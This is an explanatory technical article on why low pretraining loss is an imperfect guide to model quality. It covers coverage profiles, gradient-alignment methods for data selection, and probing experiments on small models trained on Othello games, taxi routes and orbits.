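Two models can have the same KL divergence, 4.6, but different values of Cov_N. The lottery model, which answers sensibly 1% of the time, makes every good answer about 100 times too rare, so its Cov_50 is 1 and its Cov_101 is 0. The second model handles 95.4% of prompts perfectly but makes every good answer e^100 times too rare on the other 4.6%, so its Cov_50 and Cov_1,000,000 are both 0.046. If all the answers in the data are right, the lottery model succeeds on 1% of single attempts and on 99% of prompts when it gets 460 attempts at each. The second model succeeds on 95.4% of prompts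 whether it gets one attempt or a million.

Chen and colleagues proved that good coverage is enough for repeated sampling to work. For instance, if Cov_100 is 3%, drawing 921 answers and keeping the best gives a success rate at most four percentage points below that of the data. The same reasoning holds if only a tenth of the answers in the data are right, but it then requires about ten times as many samples, and the failure rate can be up to ten times as high.

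They also proved a converse, that for any model and any N, there is some task on which the best of N answers falls short by at least half of Cov_2N. The correct answers in that task are exactly those that the model makes too rare. Real tasks are often easier than this. For example, a mathematics problem may have one correct number but thousands of acceptable solutions leading to it, and a model that makes some of them too rare can still produce the others.

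### Why the loss gives a poor estimate of coverage

A low KL divergence does imply good coverage, because an average can't stay low if too many of the values are very high. For N greater than e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N / e).

For short answers this is useful, but the divergence grows with length. The following figures assume an excess loss of 0.01 per token.

| Tokens in the answer | KL divergence | Upper limit on Cov_100 |
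|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 277% |

A limit of 277% on a probability gives no information. Lowering the limit for 1,000 tokens to 10% would require an N of about 7 × 10^43, more samples than anyone could draw. No formula could give a much lower limit in general, because Chen and colleagues constructed cases that nearly reach this one.

They found a way around it by considering how models learn, starting with a coin that comes up heads once in 1,000 tosses on average. Suppose a model estimates the chance of heads from a sample of 1,000 tosses. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no heads, in which case the model gives heads a probability of zero. The loss is then infinite the next time heads comes up, so the KL divergence is infinite too. But heads is the only outcome whose probability the model underestimates, and it accounts for 0.1% of tosses,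 so Cov_N is 0.001 for every N. If the sample had contained two heads, the model would have estimated 0.002 and would not have underestimated either outcome's probability by a factor of two.

Language models don't assign probabilities of exactly zero, but long answers have a similar effect on the divergence. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up one in 20,000 prompts and is missing from a training set of 10,000 examples. If the model has learned nothing about this kind of prompt, each token of the answers adds a little to the divergence. The divergence therefore grows in proportion to the length of the answers, but the effect on coverage cannot exceed one in 20,000.

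Training also selects directly against poor coverage. Suppose a candidate model gives 1% of answers at most a hundredth of their true probability, and 100 of the 10,000 answers in the training set are among them. Compared with the true distribution, the candidate loses at least 100 × ln 100, or about 460, in total log-probability on those 100 answers. Training selects the candidate with the highest total, so this one can be selected only if it gains at least 460 on the other 9,900. Because probabilities sum to one, it can gain that much only if the training set happens to contain the answers it overrates, and the chance of that is below 10^−156. Even with 10^100 such candidates, training would almost certainly select none of them.

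The length of the answers doesn't enter this calculation. A larger N also helps, since each neglected answer adds at least ln N to the loss. The general theorem refines this argument. Chen and colleagues summarize it by saying that coverage generalizes faster than cross-entropy, meaning that a model can reach good coverage on new prompts with fewer training examples than it needs for a low loss on them.

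The theorem applies to an ideal form of training that finds the best-fitting model in a family containing the true distribution. For simple families described by d numbers, the failure rate falls roughly as d divided by the number of training examples. A naive application to a model with a trillion parameters would require more than a trillion training examples, although Chen and colleagues call this kind of counting conservative for modern networks.

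They could analyze gradient descent only for a simplified model that learns weights on fixed features. In that model, coverage can again get worse in proportion to answer length, because steps small enough for some prompts are much too small for others. Limiting the size of each gradient removes the problem. They speculate that Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, has a similar benefit.

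### When a lower loss means worse coverage

Chen and colleagues also built a task in which coverage worsens while the loss keeps falling. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find paths through graphs. Each prompt lists the connections between points arranged in layers, and the model must write a path from start to target. Two of the eight middle layers contain a fork, so there are four valid paths, but only one matches the data. The data follow one rule at the forks in 90% of the prompts and the opposite rule in the other 10%. A feature of the graph reveals which rule applies, but it is too complicated for the model to learn in this stage of training.

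The KL divergence fell throughout, but coverage improved at first and then got worse, as the model traded performance on the rarer kind of puzzle for better performance on the common kind. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a model can't distinguish the two kinds of puzzle and assigns probability only to the two paths that the rules prescribe. It can split the probability evenly between them, or split it 0.9 to 0.1 to match the data.

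| | Even split | 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per path | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Success with one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The 0.9 and 0.1 split is the best possible prediction for a model that can't tell the puzzles apart, and it is also better for a user who wants a single answer. But a model with this split produces the rarer path less often, so it is worse for a user who can check ten answers. Whether the fall in loss was an improvement depends on how many answers the user can check.

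A second experiment varied the length of the paths. In 5% of the puzzles, half the layers contained forks that followed a rule too hard to learn. As the number of middle layers rose from 8 to 16 and then 24, the final KL divergence grew in proportion, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. A model would produce this pattern if it guessed at every such fork, because each extra fork would add to the loss but the model would still fail on the same 5% of puzzles.

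### Choosing a checkpoint by coverage

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and commonly choose the one with the lowest loss on held-out text. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament instead. For every pair of checkpoints, it measures how often one gives a held-out answer at least N times as much probability as the other. Each checkpoint's score is the largest share of answers on which any one other checkpoint beats it by that factor, and the checkpoint with the lowest score wins.

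Suppose the two models in the table are checkpoints, N is 5, and the held-out set has 900 common puzzles and 100 rare ones. On the common puzzles, the 0.9 and 0.1 checkpoint gives the right path 1.8 times as much probability as the even checkpoint does, which is too little to count. On the rare ones, the even checkpoint gives the right path five times as much probability as the other does, which is enough to count against the other. The even checkpoint therefore scores 0% and the other scores 10%. Lower scores are better, so the even checkpoint ranks higher despite its higher loss.

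The method needs only the probabilities that the checkpoints give to held-out answers, which are also used to compute the loss. It can therefore be applied to real text, where nobody can calculate the KL divergence or the coverage profile because both depend on the unknown true probabilities. The guarantee is fairly loose. With N at 100, for example, it allows the winner to make answers 1,000 times too rare about as often as the best checkpoint makes them ten times too rare, plus an allowance on the order of ten percentage points. A more elaborate version, which also draws samples from the checkpoints, removes that allowance under stronger assumptions. In the graph experiment, the tournament picked checkpoints with a better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. Chen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and results on path-finding puzzles may not carry over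 to a commercial base model.

Some of the same researchers have since applied the idea to fine-tuning. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) drops the examples a model already fits, so that the rest of the training concentrates on answers to which the model still assigns too little probability. The aim is to produce a better starting point for reinforcement learning, even if the model's loss isn't the lowest possible.

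### Confident mistakes

Averaging over tokens can also hide a mistake in a single answer. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved this for the task of repeating a string of zeros and ones exactly. Their theorem covers most transformer designs in use. If such a model confidently copies a string however far the string is extended, then for every sufficiently long version there is another string that the model copies wrongly with almost the same loss.

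The proof uses an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues, that such a transformer gives nearly the same output for two long inputs if they differ in a small enough fraction of positions. If one bit of a very long string is flipped, the model still writes the original string and so gets that bit wrong. The loss from this mistake is averaged over the whole string. If the model gives the correct bit a probability of one in a million, the loss at that position is 13.8. This adds 0.0138 to the average loss over 1,000 bits and 0.000138 over 100,000, but the copy is wrong in both cases. The gradient from the failed string shrinks in the same way, so training does less to correct the mistake as strings get longer.

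Veličković and colleagues checked this with Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, using strings of 0s and the same strings with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew, the model's probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the losses on the two strings drew closer together. The curves were noisy because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early. The theorem shows that such failures exist but not how common they are, and a test that checks whether the whole copy is correct would easily reveal them.

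Their second argument concerns answers of one token, on which loss and accuracy can also rank two models differently, as in the earlier example of models A and B. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, gets a share a of them right, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its loss is

loss = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c).

A model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80 has a loss of 0.50. One with 85% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70, because each of its mistakes has a loss of 4.6. Anyone choosing by loss would take the less accurate model. Setting the loss to 0.50 and solving for the accuracy a shows how accurate a more confident model must be to match the first model's loss.

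| Confidence | Accuracy needed for a loss of 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80.0% |
| 0.90 | 82.0% |
| 0.95 | 84.7% |
| 0.99 | 89.3% |
| 0.999 | 92.8% |

These values form an equal-perplexity curve when plotted. Models below the curve have higher perplexity than the original model, even if they are more accurate. A more accurate model can also have a higher loss because it is underconfident. For example, a model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.55, while one with 77% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80 has a loss of 0.54.

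The loss works as intended in these examples, since it measures the quality of the probabilities, and a confidence of 0.99 is a bad estimate of an 85% chance. Lowering the second model's confidence to 0.85 would reduce its loss to 0.42 without changing any of its answers, and the two measures would then agree. The disagreement is therefore smallest when a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

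That match can fail on unfamiliar data. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd or even number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy across checkpoints was −0.94, so lower loss went with higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive. Checkpoints with higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate one had one of the highest losses. This is one small model, and transformers are known to do poorly on this task at new lengths, but the result is a reason to distrust the loss whenever the test text differs from the training text.

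### From the theorems to real models

Together, the positive results guarantee success in the limit as a model's excess loss approaches zero. For a given task with answers of a fixed length, if the training text contains enough of the task's prompts and good answers, the model's success rate with enough attempts approaches or exceeds that of the people who wrote the text. For the classification tasks, the best classifier built on the model approaches the best one built on the true probabilities.

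These guarantees don't rank two imperfect models. The difference between two models' losses on the same text equals the difference between their divergences, because the unknown entropy cancels out. But a smaller divergence only lowers the upper bound on a model's errors, and a model with a higher bound may still make fewer errors, as the even split does at ten attempts.

The worked examples require an excess loss below a ten-thousandth, and no one can check whether a real model meets that requirement without knowing the entropy of human writing. The theorem on coverage also assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, which is very unlikely when that distribution covers everything people write. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption, training can produce a model with worse coverage than another setting of the parameters would give.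 They designed their tournament partly to address this problem.

The assumption that the training text contains plenty of good answers is plausible for film reviews and school mathematics. It fails for a proof that nobody has written, so a model's coverage of the existing text doesn't guarantee that it can produce that proof. In post-training, good coverage is enough for picking the best of many samples, but nobody has established the minimum that reinforcement learning needs.

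Real models may do much better than these worst cases, because a network's design and training procedure make some solutions more likely than others with the same loss. The anchor vector is one sign of this. Saunshi and colleagues wanted to use these tendencies to prove stronger guarantees, but said the main obstacle was the lack of a good theory of deep learning.

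## Measuring whether a training step helps a chosen task

Researchers can measure how one training step affects one task, even without a theory of deep learning. They measure how well the gradient of the training loss aligns with the gradient of the loss on the task. The task loss could be, for example, the model's loss on worked solutions to a set of math problems.

### The inner product of two gradients

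Let g_train be the gradient of the training loss and g_task the gradient of the task loss, both at the model's current parameters. A plain gradient descent step of size η changes the parameters by −η × g_train. If the step is small, each parameter changes the task loss by the amount it moved times the slope of the task loss in that parameter. Adding up these contributions gives

change in task loss ≈ −η × (g_task · g_train).

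The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' corresponding entries. A positive inner product means the step helps the task, and a negative one means the step harms it.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the training gradient is (1, 1), the task gradient is (2, −1) and η is 0.1. The inner product is 2 − 1 = 1, so the training step lowers the task loss by about 0.1. Moving the first parameter lowers the loss by about 0.2, and moving the second raises it by about 0.1.

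Developers usually train with Adam or a variant of it, which rescales the gradient before taking the step. Adam divides each entry by its typical size in recent steps. If the first entry has recently been around 5 and the second around 1, Adam turns (1, 1) into roughly (0.2, 1). The product with the task gradient is now 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the task loss rises by about 0.06, while the training loss still falls by about 0.12. The same batch of text can therefore help or harm a task depending on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps.

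The formula is approximate because the slopes change during the step. Ke and Fanti (2026), in *Learning What to Predict*, state a lower limit on the benefit of a plain step:

fall in task loss ≥ η × (g_task · g_train) − (K × η² / 2) × |g_train|².

K is the fastest rate at which the slope of the task loss can change. In the example, the task loss falls by at least 0.1 − 0.01K, so the step certainly helps if K is below 10. Halving the step size raises this threshold to 20.

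Papers often report the cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and is 0.32 in the example. The lengths still matter, however. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, derive a rate of exchange between the two losses for very small plain steps:

fall in task loss per unit fall in training loss = (g_task · g_train) / |g_train|² = cosine × |g_task| / |g_train|.

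In the example the rate is 0.5. If it stayed at 0.5 for a whole run, the task loss would fall by 1 when the training loss fell by 2. But the rate changes as the model learns, so one has to keep measuring it.

### Adding up the steps of a run

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used the formula to estimate how much each training example had affected a model's loss on a test example. Their method, TracIn, starts from an ideal record of how much the test example's loss falls each time training uses an example z. If training uses one example at a time, the falls recorded for all training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the test example's loss over the run.

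Keeping that record would mean testing the model after every step. TracIn replaces each measured fall with the inner product, and replaces the thousands of steps with a few saved checkpoints:

influence of z on the test example ≈ Σ over checkpoints of η × (g_z · g_test).

To check the first replacement, Pruthi and colleagues trained a network with 240,000 parameters to read handwritten digits. They compared the predicted and actual change in loss on 100 test images at individual training steps, and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence for the formula over a single step, though the network is tiny compared with language models.

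They then deliberately mislabeled 10% of the training photographs. A mislabeled photograph should have an unusually large influence on its own loss, because nothing else in the data trains the model to give that wrong answer. When they ranked the photographs by this self-influence, the top fifth contained more than 80% of the mislabeled ones. Two other methods found fewer than half in their top fifth. Rankings from an early checkpoint found more of the mislabeled deer and frogs, while those from a later checkpoint found more of the mislabeled trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

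The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the assumptions behind the ideal record unrealistic because developers train on large batches and seldom use plain gradient descent. TracIn also explains only the run that took place. If the training set contains two copies of an example, both get full credit, even though removing one might have changed nothing.

### Trial steps and conflicting gradients

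Instead of predicting the effect of a step, one can take the step, look at the result and then undo it. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, did this with networks that learn several tasks at once. They took a trial step on task i alone and measured the loss on task j for the same batch. They call the result inter-task affinity:

affinity of i onto j = 1 − (loss on j after the step) / (loss on j before it).

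A fall in loss from 0.50 to 0.49 gives an affinity of 0.02. Because the measure uses actual losses, it includes the effect of curvature, which the inner product leaves out.

Fifty and colleagues averaged the affinities over a training run and used them to decide which tasks should share a network. With five tasks on photographs of rooms, such as estimating depth and finding edges, networks trained on the chosen groups had a 10% lower test loss than one network trained on all five. In another experiment, they picked a training partner for each of nine facial attributes. The chosen partner beat a random one for seven attributes, equaled it for one, and was the worst available for the last.

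The affinities also shifted during training. Groups based on the whole run improved accuracy by 5.1% over random groups, compared with 3.7% for groups based on the first quarter. Measuring at every tenth step worked as well as measuring at every step, but measuring at every hundredth cut the gain to 2.1%. Even doubling the learning rate changed which tasks belonged together. An affinity measured in one model at one stage of training may therefore not hold in a different model or at a different stage.

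When two gradients conflict, a developer can change the step. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, remove the part of each gradient that points against the other. Suppose the training gradient is (1, 3) and the task gradient is (2, −1), so that their product is −1. The corrected training gradient is

(1, 3) − (−1 / 5) × (2, −1) = (1.4, 2.8),

where 5 is the squared length of the task gradient. The new gradient has a product of zero with the task gradient, so to first order the step no longer harms the task. With η at 0.1, the training loss falls by about 0.98 instead of 1.0. The full method corrects both gradients in this way and adds them.

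With gradient surgery, a single network learned all of 10 simulated robot-arm tasks and about 70% of a set of 50. With ordinary joint training, it learned fewer than half of each set. Separate networks eventually did as well as gradient surgery, but needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the losses curve sharply, rather than in every case. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects that the method has no clear objective at each step. Gradient surgery also works best when it makes the corrections in random order, which suggests that the conflicting part isn't always the part to remove.

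Language models may have less need for gradient surgery. *PiKE* (2025) compared the gradients of six languages in a model with a billion parameters, and of six kinds of English text in one with 750 million. The cosines started high and declined, but those between languages seldom fell below −0.1, and those between kinds of English stayed mostly positive. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) found much more conflict among individual examples. Their gradients came to oppose one another, so improvement on some examples made predictions worse on others, and overall progress slowed. Both findings can be true because averaging over many examples cancels much of what is peculiar to each. Training text as a whole can therefore help a task even when the gradients of many of its passages oppose the task's gradient.

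### How well pretraining aligns with benchmarks

To measure gradient alignment between pretraining and benchmarks, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters and, every 1,000 steps, computed the cosine between its gradient on pretraining text and its gradient on each benchmark. They then averaged the results.

| Compared with the pretraining text | Average cosine |
|---|---|
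| A separate in-house collection of text | 0.223 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 0.082 |
| MATH500 (competition math) | 0.042 |
| GSM8K (school math word problems) | 0.037 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.037 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.009 |

For comparison, gradients from batches of pretraining text from different sources had an average cosine of 0.450 with one another. The benchmark cosines are all positive, which suggests that steps to lower the pretraining loss also tended to lower the task losses. They are also small, though two random directions in a three-billion-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.00002. A step with a small cosine can still lower the task loss a lot if the task gradient is large. The cosines for the two programming benchmarks differ by a factor of four, so even tasks that look similar need separate measurements.

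Chen, Zhang and colleagues also built an optimizer, Nexus, that pushes the gradients of different training texts towards agreement. It raised the average cosine for most of the benchmarks. But on GSM8K, which had the largest gain in accuracy, the average cosine fell from 0.037 to 0.033, while the task loss ended lower and accuracy rose from 44% to 59%. Cosine differences this small are weak evidence, especially since the paper gives both 0.25 and 0.30 as the cosine with the separate text collection for what appears to be the same Nexus run.

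The setting that pushed hardest for agreement raised the cosine with the separate collection to 0.35, the highest of any, but the pretraining loss got worse and average benchmark accuracy fell from 40.2% to 37.7%. How much training helps a task depends on how far it lowers the loss as well as on the direction it takes.

Gradient alignment also varies with the type of task. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) examined a multilingual model trained to fill in missing words. The gradient for this objective aligned moderately with the gradient for classifying whole sentences, but only weakly with the gradients for labeling single words, such as tagging parts of speech.

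### Choosing text by its gradient

If the inner product identifies helpful training examples, training on the highest-scoring examples should work better than training on random ones. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on fine-tuning, starting with about 270,000 examples of instructions and responses, and a handful of examples of the target task.

"LESS: Selecting Influential Data for Targeted Instruction Tuning" first fine-tuned a model briefly on a random 5% of the data and saved four checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it computed the step Adam would take on every candidate example and the gradient on the target examples. It compressed each to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves inner products. Each candidate's score was the cosine similarity between its step and the target gradient, weighted by the learning rate and summed over the checkpoints.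 The paper used cosine similarity because short responses have larger gradients, so plain inner products filled the selection with short examples. It then trained a model on the top-scoring 5% of candidates.

| Model and test | Random 5% | 5% chosen by LESS | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, exam questions (MMLU) | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, questions in nine languages (TyDiQA) | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
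| Llama-2-7B, reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Mistral-7B, exam questions | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B, questions in nine languages | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B, reasoning puzzles | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

Training on the examples LESS chose worked better than training on random ones every time, and better than training on the whole data set in four of the six cases. On Llama-2-7B, methods that match words or topics did little better than random selection. Given a Bengali question about a passage, those methods picked other Bengali texts, such as examples of hate-speech detection, while LESS picked an English example of answering a question from a passage. The gradient reflected something about the skill as well as the subject. Like TracIn, LESS gives duplicates full credit.

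Several groups have since applied the idea to pretraining. *OPUS* (2026) scores batches of text by the step that the optimizer would actually take. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026), in *OptiSelect*, trained models of 124 million and 720 million parameters and found that scores based on AdamW, a version of Adam, worked best even when a different optimizer, Muon, was doing the training. If the first-order formula fully explained which scores work best, scores based on Muon's own step should have won. *When Losses Align* (2026) uses the inner product to set the weight of each loss in models with several pretraining losses.

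Ke and Fanti changed the prediction targets instead of the text. They continued pretraining existing models on math text, with a small helper network that could move some of the target probability from the actual next token to other plausible ones. They trained the helper to align the resulting gradient with the gradient on 1,024 GSM8K problems, which the main model never trained on. With equal training time, a four-billion-parameter model scored 59.0% on GSM8K with this method and 56.5% with ordinary training. It scored 54.3% when random vectors replaced the GSM8K gradient, so the direction of the gradient seems to matter. But after the researchers removed near-copies of benchmark problems from the text, the advantage over ordinary training shrank to 0.8 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

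### When a helpful step leads to a worse model

A step can help a task now and still belong to a run that harms it. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, both starting at 1, and

training loss = 5x² + ½y²,
task loss = 3 + x − 2y.

The training gradient at the start is (10, 1) and the task gradient is (1, −2), so their inner product is 8. With η at 0.1, the first step takes x to 0 and y to 0.9. The training loss falls at every step, but the task loss falls only at the first, from 2 to 1.2, as the formula predicts. After that, x stays at 0 and each step lowers y by 10%, which raises the task loss. By the seventh step the task loss is 2.04, above its starting value, and it keeps rising towards 3.

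*Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (2024) addresses this by treating the choice of training text as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. Each text gets a weight that stays fixed for the run. A classical result, Pontryagin's maximum principle, gives conditions that the best weights must satisfy, though other weights can satisfy them too. In these conditions, a "target vector" replaces the task gradient, and a text is good if its gradient lines up with this vector.

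The target vector accounts for the training still to come. In the example, suppose the run lasts two steps and only the final task loss counts. Working backwards from the end gives a target vector of (0, −1.8) for the first step, instead of (1, −2). Its first entry is zero because the second step would bring x to 0 anyway. The inner product for the first step is then −1.8, so taking that step should raise the final task loss by 0.18. The actual increase matches this prediction, since the task loss is 1.38 after both steps and would have been 1.20 after only one.

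Metagradients apply the same backward calculation to real training runs. A metagradient is the derivative of the final result with respect to a choice made before training, such as how heavily to weight a text. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduces an algorithm, REPLAY, that computes exact metagradients for models with billions of parameters over thousands of training steps. In standard training, however, the result can respond so erratically to small changes in the set-up that even an exact derivative is a poor guide to larger changes. The researchers therefore had to redesign the training procedure to respond more smoothly.

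They then used metagradients to choose training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and doubled the previous leader's improvement in a data-selection contest. They also chose data for Gemma-2B, a small language model, and got better results than with the full data set. *DataRater* (2025) uses metagradients to train a separate model that rates pretraining text. The rater learns from eight language models of 400 million parameters each, then filters data for models of up to a billion parameters. Training the rater takes about 58% of the computation needed to train one billion-parameter model.

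Measuring one step at a time can also undervalue text that prepares a model to learn something later. Suppose a task needs two skills at once, and the model's success is x × y, where x and y are its levels of each skill and both start at zero. Raising x alone doesn't change success while y is zero, so the gradient from a text that teaches x has zero inner product with the task gradient, even though the model needs x to succeed.

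Real models show a related effect. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared networks pretrained on language with randomly initialized ones as both learned to forecast series of numbers. In the random networks, the gradients of different series hardly agreed until between steps 64 and 256, and the loss began to fall only then. In the pretrained networks, the gradients agreed from the first step and the loss fell at once. Learning to predict text had made forecasting easier to learn, in addition to anything it had taught the models about forecasting itself.

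### Tasks without a usable gradient

These methods need a task score that changes smoothly with the parameters, and accuracy doesn't. A tiny change in the parameters leaves nearly every answer unchanged, so the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere. Researchers therefore use the loss on reference answers instead. But Xia and colleagues warn that in fine-tuning, where the answers are often long, lowering the loss on the target examples does not always raise accuracy.

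Each attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, but the probability of success changes gradually, and reinforcement learning estimates the gradient of that probability from sampled attempts. Yu and colleagues used gradients of this kind for the robot arm. If only successes are rewarded and none of the sampled attempts succeeds, the estimate is zero. The method may therefore give no signal on tasks slightly too hard for the model, where one would most like to know whether training is helping.

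The measurement also covers only the tasks chosen for it. Ke and Fanti's method raised the GSM8K score of a model with half a billion parameters from 19.2% to 22.7%, but the model's score on MMLU, which was not used in the feedback, fell from 38.1% to 35.0%. The two larger models they tested hardly changed on MMLU. The inner product with the GSM8K gradient did not show the smaller model's drop, which they found only because they also tested on MMLU.

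## Experiments with small models on synthetic tasks

A higher test score doesn't show how a model gets its answers. This is hard to find out for models trained on ordinary text, because nobody can write down the whole process that produced the text. Some researchers therefore train small models on data generated by known rules, such as the rules of a board game or the law of gravity. They can then check whether a model that predicts the data well has learned those rules.

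### A board inside an Othello predictor

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of the squares played, with no board, colors or rules.

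Predicting these games well depends heavily on tracking the position of the discs. If ten moves are legal and the player picks one at random, the lowest possible loss on the next move is ln 10, or 2.30. A model that tracked only which squares were empty would have a loss of ln 40, or 3.69, if 40 were left.

After training, Othello-GPT's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy still predicted illegal moves just 0.02% of the time on unseen games.

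They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate classifier, trained here to identify the state of each square from the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to a prediction. A two-layer probe got only 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer of Othello-GPT, compared with at least 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

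A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, did much worse, with an error rate above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this happened because the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Recovering the color requires combining this with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can do. When they trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose to 99.6%.

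A probe can also score well on information that is easy to read off the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares probes with a baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed color. It retested Othello-GPT on 1,000 new games, where 99.94% of the model's predicted moves were legal. The evidence for an internal board was strongest when discs were coded as "mine" and "yours".

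A probe can accurately read the board from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then letting the network finish its calculation. They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the change to the activations. The method worked just as well for positions that can't occur in a real game. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a fixed "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

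But the network probably uses more than the board. From about the middle of the game onward, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. When few empty squares are left, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough.

### A city map with impossible streets

A model can also predict legal moves without keeping track of anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until all are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven predicts a valid move in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose columns at random, the model also has the lowest possible loss, ln 7, until the first column fills near the end of the game.

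Vafa and colleagues proved that if a model's predictions allow every valid next token and no invalid one after every possible sequence, the model has completely recovered the rule that determines which sequences are valid. Their example shows that a model can come close to meeting this condition and still have learned almost none of the rule.

They tested models on taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

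Two new tests compared pairs of journeys. If two journeys have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations for both. If they have reached different intersections and a continuation is possible from only one of them, the model should allow it only for the journey that reached that intersection. Both tests are scored from 0 to 1.

| Training journeys | Legal next turns | Location read by a probe | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
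|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with changed lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The last column shows a practical consequence. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. But when the researchers gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced with another legal one, the model reached the destination by a valid route in only 8% of trials.

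They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in physically impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They then added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors don't explain the false map.

The kind of data seems to matter a great deal. Shortest routes contain no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn, whereas random walks go everywhere. The random-walk model also had more data (4.7 billion tokens), but quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model trained on routes with changed street lengths had 14 times as many tokens and many more parameters than the one trained on plain shortest routes, yet it did no better under detours.

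Othello gave a similar result. The model trained on random games did well on the new tests, while one trained on tournament games usually failed to recognize when two openings led to the same position. But the tournament model had only about 112,000 training games, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data's variety from that of its quantity.

### Good orbits, wrong gravity

Johannes Kepler could use the shape of a planet's orbit to predict where the planet would go. Isaac Newton later explained that shape with a law of force that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

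Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than that of a method that repeated the last position.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The task was possible, because the program found the correct law every time when the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses and positions.

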